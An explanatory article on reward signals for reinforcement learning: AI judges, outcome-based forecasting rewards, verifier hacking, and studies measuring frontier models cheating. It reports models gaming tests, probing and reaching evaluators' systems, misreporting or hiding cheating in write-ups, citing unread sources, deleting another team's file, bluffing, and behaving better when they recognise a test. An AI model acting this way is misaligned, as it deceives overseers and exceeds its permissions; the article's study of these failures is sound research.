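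Early gains from self-grading may not come from the grading itself. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved even with random rewards. A researcher who sees accuracy rise with majority-vote rewards therefore needs a control run with random rewards before crediting the vote.

### A judge that gives its own probability

Agnihotri and Kapoor included such a control when they tested a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. Most AI judges give scores that have no fixed meaning. For the question "Is the final answer correct?", this one outputs a probability. Its developers tried to make that probability *calibrated*, so that about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

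The judge is a model with 26 billion parameters and no access to the answer key. It evaluates each question with the options in both orders and averages the results, which cancels any bias toward one position. The researchers then adjusted its probabilities with two numbers, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept fixed during training.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with four different rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

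| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, and the random reward barely helped, so the improvement came from the information in the judge's scores. The judge also stayed reliable as the policy changed. Its average score remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking. Answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but they grew just as much when the answer key provided the reward.

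Better calibration may not explain the better policy. The ordinary judge's probabilities were about twice as far from the truth, yet the policy it trained was only 1.3 points worse, which is within the noise. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares answers to the same question, so a judge helps mainly by ranking them correctly. In 57 percent of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so there was nothing useful to rank.

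The judge's calibration, learned on problems of mixed difficulty, didn't carry over to hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 percent were. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1 percent on MATH500. A policy trained with the answer key reached 75.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

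An average that is too high does no harm by itself, because the algorithm subtracts the group average. If the judge had scored every answer 0.11 too high, the excess would have cancelled. The problem was the smaller gap between right and wrong answers, which earned 0.73 and 0.41 on average instead of the 1 and 0 an answer key gives. Some of the 0.41 was deliberate, because this version of the reward gave partial credit for correct steps before the first error.

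The judge accepted 65 percent of the right answers and 9 or 10 percent of the wrong ones, meaning it rated them more likely right than wrong. Only 17 percent of all answers were right, so roughly 58 percent of the answers it accepted were right. The false acceptance rate didn't grow during training, so these errors were ordinary inaccuracy rather than hacking.

Fresh labels could help calibrate the judge. At first, only 74 percent of the programs it scored above 0.9 on a set of programming problems were correct. A hundred labelled answers reduced its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. However, labels can't give the judge knowledge it lacks, and a judge that reads a program without running it may have no way to notice a rare case in which the program fails.

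These runs were also short, and the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, HealthBench scores began to fall only after step 200. The calibrated judge's good results over 100 steps are therefore weak evidence about long runs, and even weaker evidence about policies with more knowledge than the judge.

### Judging research proposals

Evaluating research proposals is one of the tasks that developers would most like to automate, but there is no answer key to reveal a bad judge, as there can be in mathematics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers prefer.

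Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, such as a question about why defences fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of others who had scored the same proposals only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept pairs with strong confidence and a difference of at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher's scores would match the label 77 percent of the time.

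The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels. The others scored as low as about 41 percent, and none of them was clearly better or worse than chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so strong performance on other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment here. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

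Commenters on *TASTE* objected that the comparison favours the human researchers, because only they could discuss their judgments. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those pairs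 by 17 points.

This pattern matters more for training than the 60 percent accuracy does. If a judge's mistakes were independent, developers could make up for them by collecting more comparisons. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time would need roughly ten times as many comparisons as one that is right 77 percent of the time to show with equal confidence which of two kinds of proposal is better. But Fable 5's mistakes on proposals for the same prompt are biased in one direction, and reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. A policy trained on those verdicts would probably learn to write proposals that echo the question, and more comparisons would only make it learn this faster.

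The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better.

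## Can the reward come from outcomes instead of opinions?

Ten researchers scored the proposals in *TASTE* by reading them. Someone could instead have run the proposed experiments and scored each proposal by its results. This is called *outcome grounding*, where the reward depends on what happens in the world or in a formal system rather than on an opinion of the answer. A confident tone that might sway a reviewer has no effect on whether a program runs.

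Outcomes differ in how long they take and how much luck affects them:

| Source of the reward | Delay | Luck | What success leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program checks a formal proof | Usually seconds | None | Whether the formal statement matches what people meant |
| A computer runs the policy's code | Seconds to hours | Little | Whether the code works on inputs nobody tested |
| Someone runs an experiment | Hours to years | Results vary between runs | Whether the result holds under other conditions |
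| An event happens or doesn't | Days to decades | A lot | Whether the forecast rested on good reasons |

People still choose the theorem, the tests and the event, and a policy can game a badly chosen test. But once they have chosen, the answer's persuasiveness no longer affects the score.

### Hard to judge, easy to check

An answer that no human can judge may still be checkable by other means. One example is a puzzle that an AI model solved in October 2026. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures. Each curve came from a *seed*, an apparently arbitrary string of 160 bits. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied these seeds without justification. The best available story was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke along the lines of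 "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

An expert could hardly have judged this claim by reading it, and it contradicted the accepted account, but a short program can check it. The program starts the generator with the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and cuts the output into 20-byte pieces. The 1,842nd piece is the seed of the curve called P-256. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result with his own version of the program, three years after he announced a bounty for the answer.

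The match can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the search tried 10,000 pieces for every second, its chance of hitting a particular 160-bit seed by accident would be about 4 in 10^37. A check that almost never accepts a wrong answer stays reliable even when right answers are very rare, unlike the judge in the third section, who accepted one wrong answer in 1,000.

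But the check shows only where the seeds came from. The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half.

The question about diet and heart attacks is harder to score by outcomes. The wait is ten years, and one patient's outcome wouldn't settle the question, because a patient who follows the diet and stays healthy might have stayed healthy without it. Developers could reward the AI for correctly predicting what a large trial will find, which is close to the original question but not the same.

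### How to pay for a forecast

Forecasting is the clearest case of a task that nobody can judge now and anyone can check later. Training on forecasts takes five steps:

1. Choose a question with a clear yes-or-no resolution and fix an information cutoff.
2. Let the policy use only information from before the cutoff, and have it state a probability p that the event will happen.
3. Wait. Developers can also use past events that the policy has no way of knowing about.
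4. Record y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
5. Pay the policy 1 − (p − y)².

If the true chance of the event is q, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The policy can't influence the middle term, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The last term is zero only if p equals q, so the policy does best by reporting the true chance. For q = 0.7:

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
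| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Statisticians call a reward with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The square is needed because if the reward were 1 minus the unsquared distance between p and y, a forecast of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and a forecast of 1.0 would earn 0.70, so the policy would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

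The best forecast, 0.7, gets the highest reward only on average. On any single question, 1.0 gets the most of the three forecasts if the event happens, and 0.5 gets the most if it doesn't.

### Four training experiments

Two of the experiments used questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents therefore implies a probability of about 70 percent.

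In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They gave the model each question once, in chronological order, along with news headlines from before the cutoff. When they reused questions, the model in effect memorized the outcomes.

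They tested it on 1,265 later questions. The Brier score in the table is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
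| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, and closed about 39 percent of the gap between its starting point and the market. Some of that improvement may come from combining seven forecasts. The best version trained only on the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199.

A proper reward doesn't help if the training algorithm distorts it. With a standard algorithm called GRPO, 39 percent of the forecasts fell within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, then divides by the group's spread. Take a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 1.0, for an event with a true chance of 0.7. After the division, the higher-scoring forecast gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference was. The forecast of 1.0 scores higher whenever the event happens,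 which is 70 percent of the time, so it averages +0.4 and training reinforces it. Without the division, it would do worse on average than 0.7, because it scores only 0.09 higher when the event happens and 0.51 lower when it doesn't.

Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 8 percent, but the model sometimes mixed languages or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, so part of the reward again depended on the text.

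*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also used AI to determine outcomes. The researchers generated questions from news published before a cutoff, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read later news to find out what had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the policy had given to the actual outcome. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes overconfidence more severely. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen gets a reward of −4.6, while a forecast of 0.5 always gets −0.69.

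They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 0.5, to 0.179. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

This method still relies on the judgment of an AI model, Gemini, but it never received the policy's forecasts, so they couldn't influence its judgments. Turtel and colleagues (2026) treat Gemini's mistakes as noise, which is right only if they are unsystematic. If Gemini tended to count announced plans as completed ones, the policy would learn to predict announcements.

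Both experiments used events that had already happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on events that had not happened yet. Every evening, the system gave three small models up to 500 questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. It looked up the answers the following evening and updated the models. Over eight days of training, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

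Over five days of observation, the system discarded about 36 percent of the questions because it didn't find their answers in time. The models could also read prediction markets and betting odds while searching the web, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up what other forecasters think. Han and colleagues leave open whether it does.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and hid the market price from it. The model did its own web searches, with filters to remove anything from after the cutoff. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

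On 265 test questions, the trained model achieved a Brier score of 0.254, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. The market did better, at 0.189. Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the model beat four commercial models, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.256, but those also did worse than always answering 0.5.

The researchers kept only questions with a market price between 10 and 90 percent, which made them harder than usual, so the score isn't comparable with those of the other experiments. Still, the result is much better evidence of improved calibration than of foresight. Good calibration by itself requires little knowledge. If 40 percent of the events in a set happen, always answering 0.4 gives a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24.

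### Luck, leaks and unusual questions

Because single outcomes depend so heavily on luck, training needs many of them. If each event has a true chance q, and a forecaster is off by δ every time, the number of independent events it takes for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error is about

16 · q(1 − q) / δ²

When q = 0.7, it takes about 84 events to show that a forecast of 0.7 is better than one of 0.5, and about 340 to show that it is better than one of 0.6. Related events provide less information, so a hundred questions about Bitcoin's price in the same week are closer to one event than to a hundred. When outcomes take years, even 84 independent events may be more than developers can collect.

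Using past events removes the wait but creates a risk of leakage. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In *feature leakage*, the material given to the model contains information from after the cutoff, for example because a web page has the wrong date. In *parametric leakage*, the model's training data already included the outcome. Leakage inflates test scores, and it does more damage in training, because the model earns reward for finding leaked answers and may never learn to forecast.

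Researchers prevent parametric leakage by using events from after the model's training data ends. Feature leakage is harder to prevent. Turtel and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to look for test questions whose headlines revealed too much. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date and used Claude Haiku to check each remaining search result. Only the live questions in *FutureWorld* avoid the problem by design, but the system can't use outcomes that arrive after the next evening.

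The choice of questions can also bias the training. Consider 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", where each event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first year. After a year, about ten will have resolved, all of them "yes", because none can resolve "no" before 2030. A policy trained only on resolved questions would learn to answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this in their test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed.

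Even then, the questions are a biased sample, because people write market questions about things that resolve clearly, publicly and fairly quickly. About three quarters of the training questions in *Do Your Own Research* were about politics, finance and cryptocurrency. Skill at answering these may not carry over to a question like whether a new safety technique will still work on much more capable models.

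### Market prices as a substitute

Developers can avoid both the wait and the luck by rewarding the policy for matching the current market price. This reduces variance but introduces bias. If an event has a true chance of 0.70 and the price is 0.65, the price is off by 0.05. A single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is off by 0.70 or 0.30, but outcomes are right on average. The average outcome of about 84 similar events would typically be off by 0.05, the same as this one price. However, averaging more outcomes keeps improving the estimate, which averaging more prices won't do if the crowd keeps making the same mistake.

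Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated the effect of luck using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the policy earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. For a second version, the correct answer set the percentage chance that a coin flip would give 100 rather than 0, and the policy earned more reward the closer it came to the result of the flip. A control version earned reward only for using the right format.

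After 512 examples, the policy trained on correct answers was right about 75 percent of the time, and the control about 67.5 percent. The policy trained on coin flips averaged about 65 percent over several runs, so on average it learned nothing useful from them.

Levy then trained small models to match the prices of the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Their estimates ended up closer to the market's prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. But he also measured success against the market's prices, so the result shows that the models learned to imitate the market, not that they forecast events better.

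The comparison probably understates how well outcome-based training works. In a note from October 2026, Levy says he used the version of GRPO that divides by the spread, which weakens his results for outcome-based training. The two studies by Turtel and colleagues, which used at least ten times as many questions, found clear gains from training on outcomes.

A more basic disadvantage of rewarding agreement with prices is that it penalizes a policy that knows more than the crowd. Suppose the crowd gives an event a probability of 0.5 and the policy correctly gives it 0.7. If the reward is 1 minus the squared distance from the price, the policy loses 0.04 by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5. The crowd is a better judge than a hurried reviewer because it has money at stake and learns from its losses, but its price is still an opinion about the outcome.

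### Right for the wrong reasons

An outcome reward doesn't depend on how the policy reached its forecast. Afifi and colleagues published a run in which their trained model estimated the chance of a diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran by 30 June 2026. The model requested a Wikipedia page and, in the same step, wrote about what "Wikipedia confirms". The leak filter then rejected the page, so the model had cited a source it never read. It did the same with another page and searched for material on the 2024 election campaign, although the question was about June 2026. It gave a probability of 0.20. The meeting didn't take place, so this forecast would earn 0.96 under the training reward.

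Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, looked for such errors in 150 runs by advanced AI agents. Runs with faulty reasoning predicted the correct outcome about as often as sound ones. The runs covered only 30 questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for sound reasoning. Some errors also don't matter on an easy question, where many lines of reasoning lead to the likely answer.

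A developer who only wants good forecasts can ignore reasoning errors if they make no difference to the forecasts. The errors matter more if people will rely on the explanation, or if a shortcut that works on today's questions fails on different ones.

Chai and colleagues therefore left outcomes out of the reward. Their agent periodically summarized its evidence and current probabilities, then continued from the summary alone. An AI judge, GLM-5.2, scored each stretch of work against a rubric covering the searches, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the summary. Serious faults such as invented facts earned −1. A judge applying this rubric could have penalized the unread Wikipedia page, which an outcome reward can't do.

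They tested the agents on 126 Polymarket questions. The table gives Brier scores, and PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms:

| Training | Without summaries | With summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| Imitating example runs | – | 0.162 |
| Rubric reward, PPO | 0.238 | 0.147 |
| Rubric reward, GRPO | 0.162 | 0.160 |

The market scored 0.134, and the best agent came close, but about four fifths of the improvement from 0.221 to 0.147 came from the summaries and the imitation stage, before any rubric reward. Training with PPO on the same rubric without summaries made forecasts worse. Comparing the forecasts with resolved events revealed this failure, so outcomes can be useful for testing a reward even when they are too slow or noisy to supply it.

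The rubric also brings back the problems of the previous section, because a policy may learn to look careful to the judge. Chai and colleagues prove that scoring each stretch of work gives a less noisy training signal than waiting for the outcome, without changing its average effect. Their proof assumes that the rubric's score equals the average reward the run will earn, given what the agent has done so far. A judge's score may not meet that assumption when the policy knows more than the judge.

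### Rewarding research by running it

In machine-learning research, an experiment can sometimes provide the outcome. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

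GPT-5.6 Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. A judge who rewarded the write-ups would have reinforced the exaggeration.

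Running the method is a better check, but the result of a run also depends on luck. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Developers who want to reward real improvements therefore need to rerun the final method themselves with fresh random numbers.

Leakage is a problem here too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method, without acknowledging this. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memorization. A published discovery can therefore test a model's inventiveness only until newer models learn about it.

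Epoch AI's experiment was a test and did not train any model on the scores. Using such scores as a training reward would take a lot of computing. A thousand attempts of this size would take three million processor hours, and reinforcement learning usually needs more attempts than that. Smaller experiments would take less computing, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Developers could also use completed experiments, rewarding the policy for predicting which of two methods did better. That would reward good judgment about ideas, but not the ability to come up with them.

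How closely these outcomes measure real success depends on the goal of the research. Running a method measures success almost directly if the goal is a higher score under a fixed computing budget, but a higher score is only a clue if the goal is to learn why the method works.

Citations are available for almost any published research, but they are a weaker kind of outcome. They take years to arrive and reflect fashion and the authors' reputation as well as quality, and researchers also cite papers to refute them. Each citation is a reader's decision that the work is worth mentioning, so a policy trained to get citations is again rewarded for approval, though from people who had time to try the idea. For conceptual work, such as a new definition of honesty for AI systems, there may be no experiment to run, and whether other researchers later use the work may be the only outcome available.

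## Can outcome checks be gamed too?

A test suite, an answer key or a simulator is still a proxy and can pass bad work, even though a confident tone doesn't affect it. If the tests for a sorting program use only short lists, a program that fails on long ones will pass. A simulator with an error in its physics can pass a bridge that would collapse. Even an accurate check may score only the end result, so an answer key can pass a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number. An AI agent working on a computer can also sometimes get around the check, for instance by changing the tests or finding the stored answers.

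How much harm these faults do depends partly on how often the policy already benefits from them when training starts.

### More answers pass, fewer are right

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, which they call *hacks*. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then

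correctness = p(1 − q)

As with the judge's approval in the third section, p can rise while correctness falls, if q rises enough.

Hacks can increase even though the verifier gives them the same reward as right answers, because training reinforces the accepted answers that the policy produces, and the more common kind gets reinforced more often. If the policy learned about hacks, right answers and rejected answers entirely separately, then under the formula that Moya and colleagues derive, q would grow only once hacks made up more than half of the accepted answers.

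In practice, different answers share features, which can lower that threshold. Suppose right answers end with a neatly formatted result more often than rejected ones, and hacks always end with one. Rewarding right answers then also reinforces the formatting, which boosts hacks the most.

The researchers ran simulations with a simple policy that makes one choice in each situation. When hacks were 50 percent of accepted answers at the start, correctness fell throughout the run. At 30 percent, it rose at first and then fell, and at 10 percent it kept rising. The acceptance rate rose in every run. A developer who stopped checking correctness after seeing it improve early in the 30 percent run would have missed the decline.

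They also trained a language model with 500 million parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. They first trained the model on examples with equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct. The hint made this hack unusually easy, so the experiment shows that a gap this large is possible but not how common such gaps are.

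More generally, developers cannot tell from the record of a training run alone how many accepted answers were right, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and model parameter. If half of the accepted answers were wrong, the verifier would have given the same verdicts, and the run would have gone exactly the same way, as if all of them were right. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing right answers. A person who reads the answers may recognize a hack at once, but only by using knowledge of correctness that the verifier didn't supply.

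### The kind of mistake matters

Two checks with similar error rates can affect training very differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven faulty checks on a task where the true score could be computed exactly. A model had to state whether a small program would allow or block an AI agent's action, and name the features that determined the decision. The programs used ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's authorization level. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in every case.

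They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each check. The true score penalizes both missing and unnecessary features. The table also shows how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations before training, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reward in training | Prefers the worse explanation | Final score by that check | Final true score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | – | 0.731 |
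| Exact score | 0 | – | 0.871 |
| Only the decision | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features suffice to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| How many of the relevant features the model names | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The decision-only check scored only the end result. The model's decisions were nearly always right, so almost every answer earned full marks, and in 137 of the 150 steps the algorithm had no score differences to learn from. The model didn't learn to game the check, but training on it didn't teach the model anything else.

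With the other two faulty checks, the model learned to pad its explanations with superfluous features, because neither check penalizes them. In one late explanation, it named eight features when three determined the decision. Answers similarly grow longer under rubrics that mostly reward inclusion.

The decision-only check couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, yet it did no more damage than the check in the last row, which ranked them fairly well. The damage depended on whether a check's mistakes rewarded something the model could easily do more of. Random errors mostly weakened the learning signal. An AI judge did no harm in this experiment, but it only had to identify which features an explanation named.

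Developers can look for such mistakes before training by writing good, padded and wrong answers and scoring them all. Arunkumar and colleagues found that this test, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow but not how bad it would be. The check that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the loss varied between set-ups.

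### When a check can confirm only one answer

For some questions, a check can confirm one answer but not another. A failing input proves that a program is faulty, but no number of passed tests proves that it is correct.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what training does in this situation. A model reads a program and answers "buggy" or "correct". If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns a reward b without any check, even when the program is buggy.

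Suppose r is 1, b is 0.8, and the model's proposed inputs work 70 percent of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.7 on average and a bluff earns 0.8, so training favours bluffing. If s is the success rate of honest attempts, the basic condition for honesty to survive is

s·r / b > 1

The ratio on the left side is 0.875 in this example, but practice can raise the success rate, s. If s reaches 85 percent before bluffs have replaced the attempts, the ratio rises to 1.06 and honesty can recover.

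To test this explanation, the researchers compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for improvement. They used a logic task with the same structure and a starting ratio of 0.95. All four models trained with the checker dipped and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68 to 85 percent of the questions at stake. All four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

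Raising the reward for "buggy" helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models ended up labeling only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, but they showed no such damage at a ratio of 2. Another option is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, three models trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent during training, and none finished above 47 percent.

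On the easier logic task, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still recover the right answer from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff, so training had changed their answers without removing their ability to work out the right one. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a probe did no better than chance, but the two experiments used different tasks and probes.

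These were small models, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked verdicts. The same incentive arises whenever a model gets a fixed reward for an answer that nobody checks. For example, developers may reward "I don't know" to discourage guessing. If that reward is too large, a model can learn to give up on problems it could have solved.

### How often current models cheat

Tests of deployed models can reveal faults that nobody planted for an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the number of models as five.

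More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concludes that the details of training matter as well as capability. When a configuration error made one test impossible, a model kept trying anyway. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and this set off a security alert.

Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI used another AI model to search the runs for cheating and regards the rates it found as lower bounds, because that model may have missed cases.

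In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so the models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly. These three figures are p, q and p(1 − q) in the earlier formula, but here the researchers knew q because they had audited every run.

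The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the models received stricter instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more than before, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching for published answers towards probing the test system.

Some of the newest models cheat much less often on more ordinary work. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using.

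The table combines results from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
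| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range suggests that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Even among Google's models, the rate varies from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the cybersecurity tests, where the tasks were harder and the models were told to break into things.

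A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in a scenario designed to tempt them into cheating. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

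If a model can recognize a test without such a hint, the measured rate could be several times too low. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one scenario, and the extra line was the one that had seemed most informative in earlier tests. The line could also have worked as a reminder to behave well, in which case a similar reminder from a user might have the same effect in real use. The experiment didn't use Gray Swan's scenarios, so its results can't be used to correct the figures in the table.

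The post also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated on only about 10 percent of runs across a wider set of scenarios, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Some of Fable 5.2's cases looked at first like mistakes by the automatic grader, because the model's description of its solution was reassuring, but closer inspection showed that the description didn't match the code.

### What a policy learns from a gamed reward

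A policy that gains reward by exploiting a faulty check may learn only a narrow trick, such as copying a hint, or it may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the general strategy *reward-seeking*. The study starts from the problem that a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

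To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader:

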